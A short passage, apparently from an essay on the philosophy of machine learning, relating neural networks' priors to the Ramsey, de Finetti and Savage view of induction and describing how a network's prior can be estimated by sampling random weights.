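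Sterkenburg relates this to a view of induction that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of subjective probability. On this view, an induction can be justified only relative to a prior, which itself has no absolute justification. The same holds for a neural network, but researchers can sometimes measure its prior by sampling random weights. An engineer can then see which functions her network favours and compare them with what she knows about birds, photographs or tides.
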